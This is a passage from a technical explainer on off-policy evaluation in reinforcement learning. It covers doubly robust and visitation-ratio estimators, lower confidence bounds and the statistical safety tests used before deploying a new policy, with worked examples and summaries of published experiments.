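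The guarantee also assumes that the log meets the conditions for off-policy evaluation. In the earlier example of a hidden cause, with Γ = 4 and one decision, a value model and importance sampling would both give 0.667 for the value of always choosing "new", when the true value is 0.5. The weighted residuals would average zero, so the doubly robust estimate would also be 0.667.

Doubly robust estimates can also be too high when the logs lack actions the candidate would take. Under the house rule that forbids a second "new" action, ordinary importance sampling converges to 0.268, which is a lower bound on the candidate's true value if returns cannot be negative. A doubly robust estimate whose value model predicts 0.75 everywhere converges to 0.748, and would do so even if two "new" actions always failed and the true value were 0.268. The logs contain no sequences with two "new" actions, so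 no residual can correct the model's prediction for them, and the estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

### Ratios of visitation frequencies

The doubly robust estimator still uses products of probability ratios, so its variance can grow exponentially with the horizon. Kallus and Uehara proved that this is generally unavoidable for methods that allow rewards and transitions to depend on the whole history. If the process is Markov, the lowest achievable variance generally grows only polynomially, and their upper bound on it rises with the square of the horizon.

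The improvement comes from asking how often each policy reaches a state and takes an action there, regardless of the path:

$$\mu_t(s,a)=\frac{p_{\pi_e,t}(s,a)}{p_{\pi_b,t}(s,a)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the candidate is in state s and takes action a at decision t, and the denominator is the same probability for the behaviour policy.

Suppose each reward depends only on the current and previous actions, so the state can be the previous action. The candidate picks "new" twice in a row with probability 0.64 and the behaviour policy with probability 0.04, so the visitation ratio is 16 at both the second and tenth decisions. By the tenth, the product of weights can exceed a million. The mean squared weight at that decision is 10.6 with visitation ratios and about 131,000 with products.

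This works only if the state contains everything relevant from the past. Suppose instead that patients suffer harm if they receive at least seven "new" doses out of ten, but the evaluator still uses only the previous action as the state. The ratio at the tenth decision corrects the frequencies of the last two actions and leaves the first eight as the behaviour policy chose them. The evaluator would estimate that the candidate harms 0.7% of patients, when it would harm 88%. Treating the whole history as the state avoids this error, but the visitation ratio then becomes the product of weights again.

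Visitation ratios also have to be learned from the log, even when the evaluator knows the behaviour policy exactly. Unlike the product of weights, which depends only on the two policies, these ratios depend on how the environment responds.

### Double reinforcement learning

Double reinforcement learning, which Kallus and Uehara propose, replaces the products of weights in the doubly robust estimator with learned visitation ratios. The evaluator divides the trajectories into several parts to avoid judging predictions on the records used to fit them. For each part, the evaluator learns the Q-function and the ratios from the other parts and computes the doubly robust terms. The evaluator then averages these terms over the whole log.

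Statisticians call the Q-function and the ratios nuisances because the evaluator needs them only to estimate the value. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) gives the method's error as the usual sampling error, of order 1/√n for n records, plus the product of the two nuisance errors. With 10,000 records, 1/√n is 0.01. If each nuisance has an error of about 0.1 on a comparable scale, their product is also about 0.01. In large logs, the method reaches the lowest achievable variance if both nuisance errors shrink faster than n to the power −1/4. Flexible machine-learning methods can often meet that rate, although their errors shrink more slowly than the error of a simple average.

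Long trajectories offer a further gain if the environment also behaves the same way at every step. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that the best achievable squared error then falls with the total number of steps instead of the number of trajectories. A log of 100 patients with 1,000 measurements each can then give errors on the scale expected from 100,000 records. One very long trajectory can be enough if the influence of past states fades over time and the visitation ratios stay bounded. If the environment's behaviour can change from step to step, reliable estimates over an infinite horizon require the candidate to be close enough to the behaviour policy that the weights grow more slowly than discounting shrinks the rewards.

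### Learning the ratios without completeness

Every visit the candidate makes to a state either starts a trajectory or follows from an earlier visit. This gives an equation for the visitation frequencies, and many methods learn the ratio by reducing violations of that equation. They measure the violations with a second class of functions, called critics. The methods' guarantees typically require the critics to detect any violation that a wrong ratio could cause, a condition much like completeness.

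In July 2026, van der Laan and Kallus introduced fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation, or FORE, which needs no critics. It estimates a single discounted visitation ratio for all decisions together:

1. Start with a ratio of 1 for every state and action.
2. For each logged transition, draw an action that the candidate might take in the next state.
3. Form a mixture of starting states, with a total share of 1 − γ, and the next states and actions from step 2, with a share of γ. Weight each next state by the current ratio of the record it came from.
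4. Fit a new ratio between this mixture and the log, then return to step 3.

Averaging each logged reward times its fitted ratio gives an estimate of (1 − γ) times the candidate's value.

FORE doesn't need completeness because its update and its fitting step both work with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. An exact update brings the ratio closer to the truth by a factor of at least γ in this measure. The fitting step minimises the same kind of divergence, so it doesn't undo this progress if the true ratio is in the class. In fitted Q evaluation, the Bellman update shrinks errors weighted by the candidate's visits, but the regression minimises errors weighted by the logged data. That mismatch caused the growing error in the seven-state example.

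The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The log covers the starting states and actions and the ones the candidate reaches one step after a logged state.
- The class of ratios contains the true one, or a close approximation to it.
- The true ratio is positive wherever there are logged data, and not too close to zero too often.
- The logarithms of the candidate ratios are bounded, and the set of them is convex and not too complex.

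The result is compatible with the hardness proofs because they assume a suitable class only for the values. FORE assumes coverage of the states that matter, and it assumes a suitable class for the ratios.

The fitted ratio can also stabilise fitted Q evaluation by reweighting its regressions towards the states the candidate visits. In the seven-state example, this reduces the factor multiplying the error at each update from 2.1 to 0.80. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) shows that, with good coverage, it is enough for one class to contain the true Q-function and another to contain the true ratio.

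In their 2026 paper, van der Laan and Kallus tested the methods on a synthetic problem with continuous states and actions, where the classes contained the true Q-function and the true ratio but were not complete. With 10,000 transitions and 300 repetitions, the typical errors in the estimated value were:

| Method | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fitted Q evaluation | 41,800 |
| Fitted Q evaluation with FORE weights | 0.052 |
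| Q-function learned with critics | 0.025 |
| Rewards reweighted with the FORE ratio | 0.428 |
| Rewards reweighted with ratios from two critic methods | 0.319 and 0.543 |

FORE estimated the ratio most accurately, but a critic method gave the best value estimate, although the researchers had tuned the critics favourably. Reweighting the rewards directly also became less accurate as the discount factor γ approached 1. Its errors were roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the error about five times as large.

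In these experiments, FORE's class contained the right ratio, but a developer with real data could not assume this. Van der Laan and Kallus warn that learning the ratio can be at least as hard as learning the values when overlap is weak, the states have many dimensions or the candidate nearly always picks the same action.

They also give a version for logs with gaps. It learns which states and actions the log covers, and counts the candidate's rewards only until the candidate first reaches a state or action that isn't covered. If rewards are never negative, the result is a lower bound on the candidate's value, before allowing for estimation error. The method also estimates the share of the candidate's discounted time that it left out. Multiplying that share by the lowest and highest possible rewards gives a range for the value, much like the range of 0.268 to 0.908 under the house rule.

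In simulations with incomplete coverage and 10,000 records, this version had a median error of 0.0067 in the reward collected before the first gap. Standard FORE had an error of 0.315, though it was not designed to estimate that quantity. When the log covered everything, the two versions estimated the ratio about equally well.

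## From an estimate to a lower confidence bound

Any of these estimates can exceed the candidate's true value by chance. A lower confidence bound allows for this by subtracting a margin from the estimate. The size of the margin depends on how much the evaluator assumes about the data.

### What a 95% bound promises

A procedure that computes a lower bound L from a log has an error rate of at most δ if

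$$\Pr\big(L\le V(\pi_e)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over possible logs, not over the candidate's value.

A bound can meet this definition and still be useless. For example, a procedure could ignore the log and report a lower bound on the success rate of 0 with probability 0.95 and 1 with probability 0.05, which is a valid 95% bound for every policy. A good procedure must also give bounds close to the true value. When a bound fails, δ doesn't limit how far it exceeds the true value.

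The share of accepted policies that are worse than the baseline can be much larger than δ. Suppose a company tests 100 candidates, of which 90 are slightly worse than the baseline and 10 are better. If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing and each good one has a 50% chance, an average of 4.5 bad and 5 good candidates pass. Nearly half of the accepted policies are worse than the baseline, even though every bound has the correct error rate.

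Many papers report two-sided intervals. Under a normal approximation, the lower end of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors below the estimate, which makes it a 97.5% lower bound. A 95% lower bound is only 1.645 standard errors below.

### Five ways to set the margin

Let Xᵢ be the weighted return of trajectory i, X̄ the average over n trajectories, and b the largest possible weighted return. In the two-decision example, b is 16, the weighted return of a success after two "new" actions.

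Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the trajectories are independent and that every Xᵢ lies between 0 and b:

$$L=\bar X-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Hoeffding's margin has to be large enough for any distribution between 0 and 16, which can have a variance as high as 64. The weighted returns in the example have a variance of 7.8. Hoeffding's lower bound therefore takes about 106,500 trajectories to exceed the baseline of 0.72, compared with 5,900 under the normal approximation.

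The empirical Bernstein inequality makes the same assumptions but also uses the sample variance V̂:

$$L=\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The range b now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The bound exceeds the baseline after about 20,400 trajectories.

Anderson's inequality starts from the share of weighted returns at or below each level. It raises these shares by a margin that covers sampling error and computes the lowest average consistent with them. The result depends on the largest weighted return in the log instead of the largest possible one, which helps greatly when the largest possible one is extremely large and never occurs. In the two-decision example, the largest possible weighted return, 16, occurs in 3.2% of trajectories, so there is no advantage. The version that Thomas and colleagues use would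 need about 131,000 trajectories. It also requires all the trajectories to come from the same behaviour policy, while the other two inequalities allow a mixture.

The Student's t lower bound is the estimate minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, about 1.645 for a 95% bound in large logs. This bound is exact if the weighted returns are normally distributed, and approximately right if there are enough of them for their average to be close to normal. The bootstrap draws n trajectories from the log with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The simplest 95% lower bound is the value that 5% of the recomputed estimates fall below. The bootstrap relies on the log being representative of what the behaviour policy produces.

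| Method | Main assumption beyond independent trajectories | Trajectories until the bound clears 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Known range | 106,500 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Known range | 20,400 |
| Anderson | Known lower limit, one behaviour policy | 131,000 |
| Student's t | Average close to normal | 5,900 |
| Bootstrap | Log is representative | About 5,900 |

These figures again suppose that the estimate happens to equal the true value.

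### When the cheaper bounds fail

The t bound and the bootstrap need far less data because they are not guaranteed to hold for a log of any particular size. How badly they fail depends on whether the weighted returns are skewed left or right.

In the two-decision example with 1,000 trajectories, the 95% t bound is too high in about 4% of logs, which is within the permitted rate. If the evaluator instead scores each success as 0 and each failure as −1, the t bound is too high in about 10% of logs. With 100 trajectories, it is too high in about 44%.

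The heaviest weighted return is now −16, for a failure after two "new" actions. It occurs in 0.8% of trajectories, so about 45% of logs with 100 trajectories contain none. With such a log, the estimate is too high, and the margin is too small because the candidate's returns appear less variable than they are. The bootstrap can't correct this, since no resample can contain a kind of trajectory that the log lacks.

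Shifting the returns so that the lowest possible one is 0 makes missing trajectories lower the estimate instead of raising it. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) normalised returns for this reason, after preliminary experiments without normalisation gave overconfident bounds. The paper calls bootstrap bounds "semi-safe" because they approximate the permitted error rate without guaranteeing it. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap adjusts for skew, but it still depends on the log being representative.

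### Capping the largest weighted returns

The strict inequalities become useless over longer horizons because the range grows exponentially. With ten decisions, the largest weight in the example is about a million, and getting the same margin of 0.06 from Hoeffding's bound would take about 460 trillion trajectories.

Thomas and colleagues avoided this in 2015 by capping the weighted returns. If returns are never negative, replacing every X above a cap c with c can only lower the expected average. A valid lower bound on the capped average is therefore also a valid lower bound on the candidate's value, and the range in the empirical Bernstein inequality falls from b to c. The procedure has four steps:

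1. Rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and calculate the weighted return of each trajectory.
2. Set aside one twentieth of the trajectories, and use them to predict which cap would give the highest bound on the rest.
3. In the remaining nineteen twentieths, replace each weighted return above the cap with the cap.
4. Apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to the capped values, with c in place of b.

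The inequality holds only if the cap is chosen independently of the data used in steps 3 and 4. If the evaluator tried many caps on the same trajectories and kept the highest bound, the selection would favour caps that benefited from chance, and the error rate could exceed δ. Thomas and colleagues describe their way of choosing the cap as ad hoc, but a poor independent choice only loosens the bound and does not invalidate it.

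A low cap leaves out part of the expected return, while a high one leaves a wide range. With 200 trajectories in the two-decision example, the typical 95% lower bound is −0.45 without a cap and 0.17 with a cap of 1. With 20,000 trajectories, the range affects the bound much less, but lowering the cap from 16 to 15 would still reduce the expected estimate by 0.032, more than half of the candidate's lead over the baseline.

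The method can also run in reverse, taking a level of performance and computing the confidence with which the data support at least that level. A team can therefore plot its confidence in every possible gain or loss before deciding whether to deploy the policy.

Evaluators can also control large weights by smoothing them instead of capping them. Rawat describes a 2024 method that smooths the weights logarithmically and gives bounds that remain valid when the evaluator uses them to select a policy.

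### The two experiments from 2015

The first test used a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Importance sampling on 100,000 trajectories of 20 decisions each estimated the new policy's normalised value at 0.191. The largest weighted return in the log was about 316, but the largest possible one exceeded a billion.

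| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped weighted returns | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The normalised value is always at least 0, so the last two bounds contain no information. Nearly all of the −129,703 comes from the term containing the range b. The best cap was about 100, far below the largest possible value but high enough to affect few trajectories.

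The second test used an advertising simulator that Adobe had fitted to data from a large company's website. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times per user, and each click earned a reward of 1. Over a million simulated runs of each policy, the existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086, an improvement of about 12%.

With 2 million logged trajectories, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, less than 1% above the existing policy's value. Thomas and colleagues note that such a small gain might not justify the cost of switching. With 3 million more trajectories, the bound rose to 0.0803, a gain of about 5%. They then ran the new policy for a million trajectories and recomputed the bound from all 6 million. The paper gives the result as 0.81, which must be a misprint, probably for 0.081, because the new policy averages only 0.086 clicks.

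The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect 2 million trajectories fairly quickly, but a hospital could not. The strict guarantee also requires far more data than a direct trial. If clicks are independent, about 2,600 trajectories under the new policy would be enough for a normal-approximation bound to exceed 0.0765.

### Bootstrapping with a learned model

Hanna and colleagues wanted bounds for settings such as robotics, where data are scarce. They gave up the strict guarantee and combined the bootstrap with a learned model of the environment:

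1. Draw n trajectories from the log with replacement.
2. Fit a model of the transitions to this resample.
3. Simulate the candidate in the model and average its returns.
4. Repeat 2,000 times, and take the value that 5% of the averages fall below.

They also tested a version that bootstraps a self-normalised doubly robust estimate, which uses the model only to reduce variance. On mountain car and on CliffWorld, where a moving point must avoid cliffs on its way to a goal, both versions approached the true value with less data than bootstrapped importance sampling. The error rates were close to 5% or lower, except when the log had as few as two trajectories.

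The model-based version has a serious weakness. The bootstrap measures how much the estimate varies between resamples, and a wrong model can give nearly the same wrong answer every time. In the earlier straight-line example, the estimate settles at 0.738 in large logs, when the candidate is worth only 0.684. The error rate of the supposed 95% bound then rises with the amount of data:

| Trajectories | Share of logs in which the bound is too high |
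|---|---|
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | About half |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

With 10,000 trajectories, the typical bound is about 0.72, above the 0.714 that the current policy achieves in this environment. The team would probably replace its policy with a worse one while believing it had 95% confidence that the new policy was better.

Hanna and colleagues found model bias in CliffWorld when they used a type of model that could not represent the true dynamics. Their bound settled too far below the true value. This error happened to be safe, but they point out that a bias in the other direction would make the method unsafe. Bias can also arise when the log has no data on an action, because the model then relies on an assumption about its effect. In mountain car, they assumed that an untried action leaves the car where it is, which lowered the estimates.

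They proved an upper limit on the bias, but this limit grows with the largest possible return, and subtracting it would undo much of the reduction in data needed. They advise checking the model's errors on held-out trajectories, reweighted towards those the candidate would produce, and using the doubly robust version if the model's quality is unknown.

The doubly robust version has a different bias in small logs. Self-normalisation pulls its estimate towards the behaviour policy's value, so the lower bound can be too high for a candidate that is worse than the behaviour policy. Hanna and colleagues argue that this is harmless if the bound is only used to check whether the candidate beats the behaviour policy, since the pull alone doesn't lift the estimate above that policy's value.

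### What newer bootstraps have gained

In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) generate artificial logs instead of resampling the real one. They estimate the environment from the real log, simulate new trajectories in it under the behaviour policy, and apply a tabular form of fitted Q evaluation to each artificial log. The spread of the results indicates the sampling error of the original estimate. Resampling whole trajectories would waste information, because it can't combine the start of one patient's stay with the end of another's, and resampling single transitions would ignore the dependence between the steps of a trajectory. Their method can also use fragments of trajectories, which suits incomplete records.

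The intervals provably reach the correct coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, as the log grows. The proof requires a finite table of states and actions and a log that includes every state and action the candidate can reach. Using a table avoids the error that comes from wrongly assuming a linear relationship, but the state must still contain everything relevant from the past.

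In a small problem with ten decisions and 100 logged trajectories, their 95% intervals had an average width of 1.36, compared with 1.53 for intervals from resampling trajectories and 1.77 for intervals from resampling transitions. All three types of interval covered the true value in 92% or 93% of repetitions.

The results were worse in a gridworld with a cliff, where falling off costs 50 points:

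| Logged trajectories | Coverage, simulated logs | Coverage, resampled trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 93% |
| 100 | 86% | 99% |
| 200 | 88% | 94% |
| 500 | 95% | 93% |

Each figure comes from 100 repetitions, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little, but 72% is clearly too low. Wang and colleagues describe the new intervals as much shorter in this setting, which is true with 50 trajectories. With 200, the 95% intervals from the two methods had almost the same width, and the new ones covered the true value less often. For a decision about safety, the older method looks better at these sample sizes.

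### Correcting synthetic data with real data

Generative models can now produce synthetic trajectories in large numbers, which makes it tempting to treat them as extra data. They carry over the model's errors, so Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, use real trajectories to correct them. Their estimate of the candidate's value is

$$\hat V=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde G_i}_{\text{synthetic average}}+\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(w_jG_j-\bar G_j\big)}_{\text{correction}},$$

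where the G̃ are returns of synthetic trajectories under the candidate, wⱼGⱼ is the weighted return of real trajectory j, and Ḡⱼ is the average synthetic return from the same starting state. One half of the log trains the model and the other half supplies the correction. The researchers then swap the halves and average the two results. A normal approximation gives the interval.

The weighted correction removes the model's error on average, as in a doubly robust estimate. So the interval is valid in large samples even with a bad model, as long as the log has overlap and the weights are bounded.

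The gain in precision is limited because the model accounts only for differences between starting states. In the two-decision example, every trajectory starts in the same state, so the two synthetic terms cancel and the interval is no narrower than one from reweighting alone.

Mandyam and colleagues tested their methods on inventory, robotics and sepsis simulators and on hospital records. They report that the intervals covered the true values and were at least as narrow as those from methods using only real data. They sometimes cap the weights at √n, and their theory does not account for the resulting bias. When returns are never negative, this bias makes a lower bound more conservative.

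They also propose an interval for one starting state, such as patients at the same stage of a disease. It uses conformal prediction, which finds a range that contains a new observation with a chosen probability. The theorem guarantees coverage of the difference between individual real and synthetic returns, up to an approximation error, but not of the average difference. Suppose the policy returns 12 with probability 0.96 and −20 with probability 0.04, but the model never generates the −20. The difference is 0 in 96% of cases, so a 90% range can consist of 0 alone. The interval for the policy's value would then contain only 12, although the true value is 10.72.

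### Bounds from the Bellman equation

Bounds based on trajectory weights remain wide over long horizons. In 2020, several groups instead built intervals from the Bellman equation, which avoids multiplying probability ratios and doesn't require the behaviour policy's probabilities.

Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, look for every Q-function that could plausibly be the true one. They measure how badly a function Q violates the Bellman equation in the log, and call this loss L̂(Q). The lower bound is the lowest value among the functions that violate it only slightly:

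$$L=\min_{Q\in\mathcal F}\ \big\{\text{average of }Q\text{ over the starting states and actions}\ :\ \hat L(Q)\le\lambda\big\}.$$

The tolerance λ is large enough that the true Q-function meets the condition with high probability. A further small allowance accounts for error from sampling the starting states.

Feng and colleagues compute the loss by multiplying the residuals of pairs of records, and they give more weight to pairs of similar records. The noise in two independent records averages out, so the true Q-function's loss approaches zero as the log grows. An average of squared residuals would not work as the loss, because random rewards and transitions make it positive even for the true Q-function.

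The guarantee requires the true Q-function to be in the class 𝓕. In tests on two control tasks, the intervals contained the true value and were narrower when the class had fewer features. Feng and colleagues warn that using fewer features also makes the class more likely to leave out the true Q-function.

The choice of class 𝓕 matters a lot because the general formula for λ is very conservative. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy's value can exceed 20. Under this formula, excluding a Q-function that is 20 too low everywhere takes about 38 million transitions. With less data, whether the interval is informative depends on how the evaluator restricts 𝓕.

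Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this method because it assumes independent transitions, which logged trajectories seldom provide, and because its width shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size. Halving the width therefore takes 16 times as much data, rather than the usual four. Their alternative finds the candidate's lowest value over a set of environments close to the logged frequencies. Instead of independence, it requires that the logged trajectories follow the behaviour policy and the environment's transition probabilities, and it can work with a single trajectory. It also needs a finite number of states, all of which the behaviour policy visits.

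In *CoinDICE*, Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020) build a confidence interval by varying the weight of each record. They consider every set of weights within a small distance of equal weights on all n records. For each set, they find visitation ratios that satisfy the equation for the candidate's visits and calculate the candidate's value. The lowest and highest values form the interval. The bootstrap also changes how often each record counts, but this method takes two optimisations instead of thousands of repetitions.

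The permitted distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with the constant chosen to give 95% coverage in large samples. Dai and colleagues also proved a finite-sample version, but found that it can be conservative and tested the large-sample version. On two standard gridworld tasks, with 200 repetitions, its intervals were narrower than those from Student's t, the bootstrap or empirical Bernstein applied to reweighted returns, and their coverage was closer to the intended level.

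Dai and colleagues' test on a simulated robot arm is weaker evidence. To allow for the error of their neural networks, they counted an interval as correct if it contained the median estimate of many networks trained on the logged data. This check can't reveal an error that all the networks share. Even by this standard, coverage fell short of the intended level, probably because the optimisation did not fully converge.

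Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, measure the error from a wrong model instead of the error from limited data. They combine a Q-function q and a visitation ratio w in one expression:

$$L(w,q)=q(s_1,\pi_e)+\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[r+\gamma\,q(s',\pi_e)-q(s,a)\big].$$

Here q(s, π_e) is the average of q over the candidate's actions in state s, and 𝔼_w is an average over the logged data weighted by w. The expression equals the candidate's value if either q is the true Q-function or w is the true ratio, even if the other is wrong. So if the class of Q-functions contains the true one, the candidate's value lies between the lowest and highest results the expression gives across the class. A well-chosen w narrows this range.

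For example, suppose the evaluator in the two-decision problem uses the slightly wrong weights from before, based on a probability of 0.18 instead of 0.20. The class of predictions contains the true one and every constant from 0.70 to 0.80. With unlimited data, the expression ranges from about 0.779 to 0.796, which includes the true value of 0.78. With the correct weights, the range would shrink to the single value 0.78.

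If both classes are convex, the evaluator doesn't need to know which one to trust, because the same two numbers form the interval in either case and only their order changes. The interval is valid if either class contains the right function, and its width shows how far the other class is from containing it. If neither class contains the right function, the interval is not guaranteed to be valid.

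Because the method ignores sampling error, its intervals often missed the true value in small samples of CartPole data. After Jiang and Huang bootstrapped the intervals, all of them in the test contained the true value and were only moderately wider. They still warn against taking such intervals at face value in applications, because no one can verify from the log that either class contains the right function.

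## The test that decides whether to deploy

A lower confidence bound leads to a decision once the developer compares it with the baseline. If ρ is the baseline, π_c the candidate and L the lower bound from the log D, the safety test returns

$$
\begin{cases}\pi_c & \text{if } L(\pi_c,D)\ge\rho,\\ \text{No Solution Found} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy whose value is below ρ is at most δ. Returning "No Solution Found" never counts as an error, because the current policy then stays in use. An algorithm that always gave this answer would therefore be safe, but it would never improve the policy.

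### What a failed test means

The test can accept a worse policy or reject a better one. The error rate δ limits only the first error. How often the test rejects a better policy depends on the size of the improvement, the amount of data and the estimator.

In the two-decision example, the candidate is worth 0.78 and the baseline 0.72. When the test uses ordinary importance sampling and a normal approximation on 1,000 logged trajectories, the candidate passes in only about 17% of logs. A candidate worth exactly 0.72 would pass in 5%. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a candidate is no better than the baseline, since the better candidate fails about 83% of the time and the equal one 95%.

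The team can conclude that a candidate is worse only if its upper confidence bound falls below the baseline. If the baseline lies between the two bounds, the team can't conclude that the candidate is better or worse, but it can collect more data or use a more precise estimator. It could also tolerate more risk. Raising δ from 5% to 20% would increase the good candidate's chance of passing from 17% to about 44%. That may be reasonable for a website where a bad policy loses a few clicks for a day, but it would be hard to justify for a drug.

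### Putting the guarantee on the algorithm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, generalise the safety test to other kinds of harm. They treat the learning algorithm a as a function that takes data D and returns a policy a(D). The designer must make sure that

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. Algorithms that meet such constraints are the Seldonian algorithms mentioned earlier, which take their name from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Setting g to the baseline minus the policy's value gives the ordinary safety test. A user can also impose several constraints, each with its own δ.

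The probability covers everything the algorithm does with the data, including its search for a good policy. The algorithm therefore needs the option of not returning a new policy. If it always had to return one, it could not meet the guarantee with only a handful of trajectories, or when no available policy reaches the baseline. If g measures harm relative to the current policy, the algorithm can return that policy, for which g is exactly zero.

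They tested this on insulin doses in a detailed simulator of type 1 diabetes. They measured harm as the prevalence of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. A standard learning algorithm often proposed policies that made hypoglycaemia more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. It could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. The constraint protects only against harms that the user specifies.

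### Why testing many candidates breaks the guarantee

If a team tests 20 candidate policies, all exactly as good as the baseline, each on independent data at the 5% level, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests on a shared log are not independent, so the probability would differ, but it can still be far above 5%. Thomas and colleagues point out that testing even two candidates can raise the error rate to 2δ.

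The selected candidate's estimate is also too high on average. In the two-decision example with 1,000 trajectories, the standard error is about 0.088. If all 20 candidates are really worth 0.72 and their estimates have that standard error and independent errors, the highest estimate will be 0.885 on average.

The Bonferroni correction would test each candidate at 0.25%. For the good candidate in the example, the lower bound would exceed the baseline after about 17,100 trajectories instead of 5,900. The correction also requires a count of the candidates, and a learning algorithm that adjusts thousands of parameters has in effect compared an enormous number of policies.

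The same problem arises when the learner maximises the bound itself. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), a method for controlling buses on flexible routes, learns a lower bound on performance from operations data, searches for the policy with the highest bound, and uses that bound as a certificate for deployment. The search is a sensible way to find a candidate that will pass, but the certificate needs either fresh data or a bound that holds for all the policies at once.

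### One candidate, one test

Thomas and colleagues' remedy from 2015 is to let the search look at as many policies as it likes, but on separate data:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. For each policy in the search, use the training set to predict the lower bound that the test set would give.
3. Among the policies predicted to pass, choose the one with the highest self-normalised estimate. If none is predicted to pass, choose the one with the highest predicted bound.
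4. Compute the chosen policy's lower bound once, on the test set. Return the policy if the bound reaches the baseline, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

The test set played no part in choosing the candidate, so the candidate counts as a fixed policy in the test, and an ordinary 95% bound is valid. In the two-decision example, a test that needs 5,900 trajectories would require a log of about 7,400. The number of extra trajectories is the same whether the search considered 20 policies or 20 million. But the training set is small, so the search may pick a poor candidate and waste the test.

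With few trajectories, the search tends to overfit. It finds a policy that looks excellent on the training set and then fails. Thomas and colleagues therefore added a version that considers only mixtures of a new policy π and the initial policy π₀:

$$\mu_\alpha(a\mid s)=\alpha\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a\mid s).$$

If α is 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. Cross-validation chooses α by repeatedly fitting a policy on part of the training set and checking it on the rest. A small α keeps the candidate close to the initial policy, where the log is most informative, but limits how much it can improve.

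On the mountain car task, the method could safely improve the policy with 900 trajectories, using the strict bound based on capped weighted returns. Cross-validation reduced this to 400. With 50 trajectories and no cross-validation, the method never changed the policy in 100 trials under the strict bound. Student's t needed less data than the strict bound, and the bootstrap needed the least, but neither guarantees the error rate. With 5,000 trajectories, all three led to an optimal policy.

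### Reusing the test data

A team whose candidate fails will usually want to try again. If it adjusts the policy in response to the failure and retests it on the same trajectories, the test set has become part of the training set. After enough attempts, some policy will pass because it fits chance features of that data.

Thomas and colleagues studied this in an incremental algorithm called Daedalus. It runs the best policy accepted so far, adds the new trajectories to the training and test sets, and looks for a further improvement. The original version discards its test data whenever it accepts a new policy. Each round then has an error rate of at most δ, and errors over k rounds can add up to kδ. (The paper gives 2δ for k rounds, which is right only for two.)

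A second version, Daedalus2, keeps the old test data. Those data helped decide which policy to run, and that policy produced new training data that shaped the next candidate. The candidate therefore depends partly on data that the algorithm reuses to test it, so the guarantee strictly holds only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues still recommend this version because they expect the bias to be small and the strict bound to be more than conservative enough to offset it, and because the growing test set makes later improvements much easier to detect.

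In experiments on mountain car, Daedalus2 wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, against the 5% allowed. It made no errors in a gridworld or in a digital-marketing problem, though the digital-marketing problem had only ten trials. These low rates are encouraging, but they partly reflect which candidates were tested. A test can wrongly accept a candidate only if it is worse than the baseline, and a search for policies likely to pass comfortably may produce few of those. The rates would probably be higher for a learner that often proposes policies slightly worse than the baseline.

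### Looking repeatedly as data arrive

The guarantee can fail even with a single fixed candidate. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an analyst who collects more data because the first confidence interval is inconclusive. The final sample size then depends on the data, so the interval is no longer valid.

For example, suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the baseline, and the team computes an ordinary 95% lower bound at ten equally spaced points as the log grows. The probability that at least one bound exceeds the baseline is about 17%. If the team keeps checking forever, a random fluctuation is certain to eventually be large enough for the candidate to pass.

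Waudby-Smith and colleagues repair this with confidence sequences. An ordinary bound makes a separate promise for each sample size. A confidence sequence makes one promise for all of them:

$$\Pr\big(L_t\le V(\pi_c)\ \text{for every } t\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

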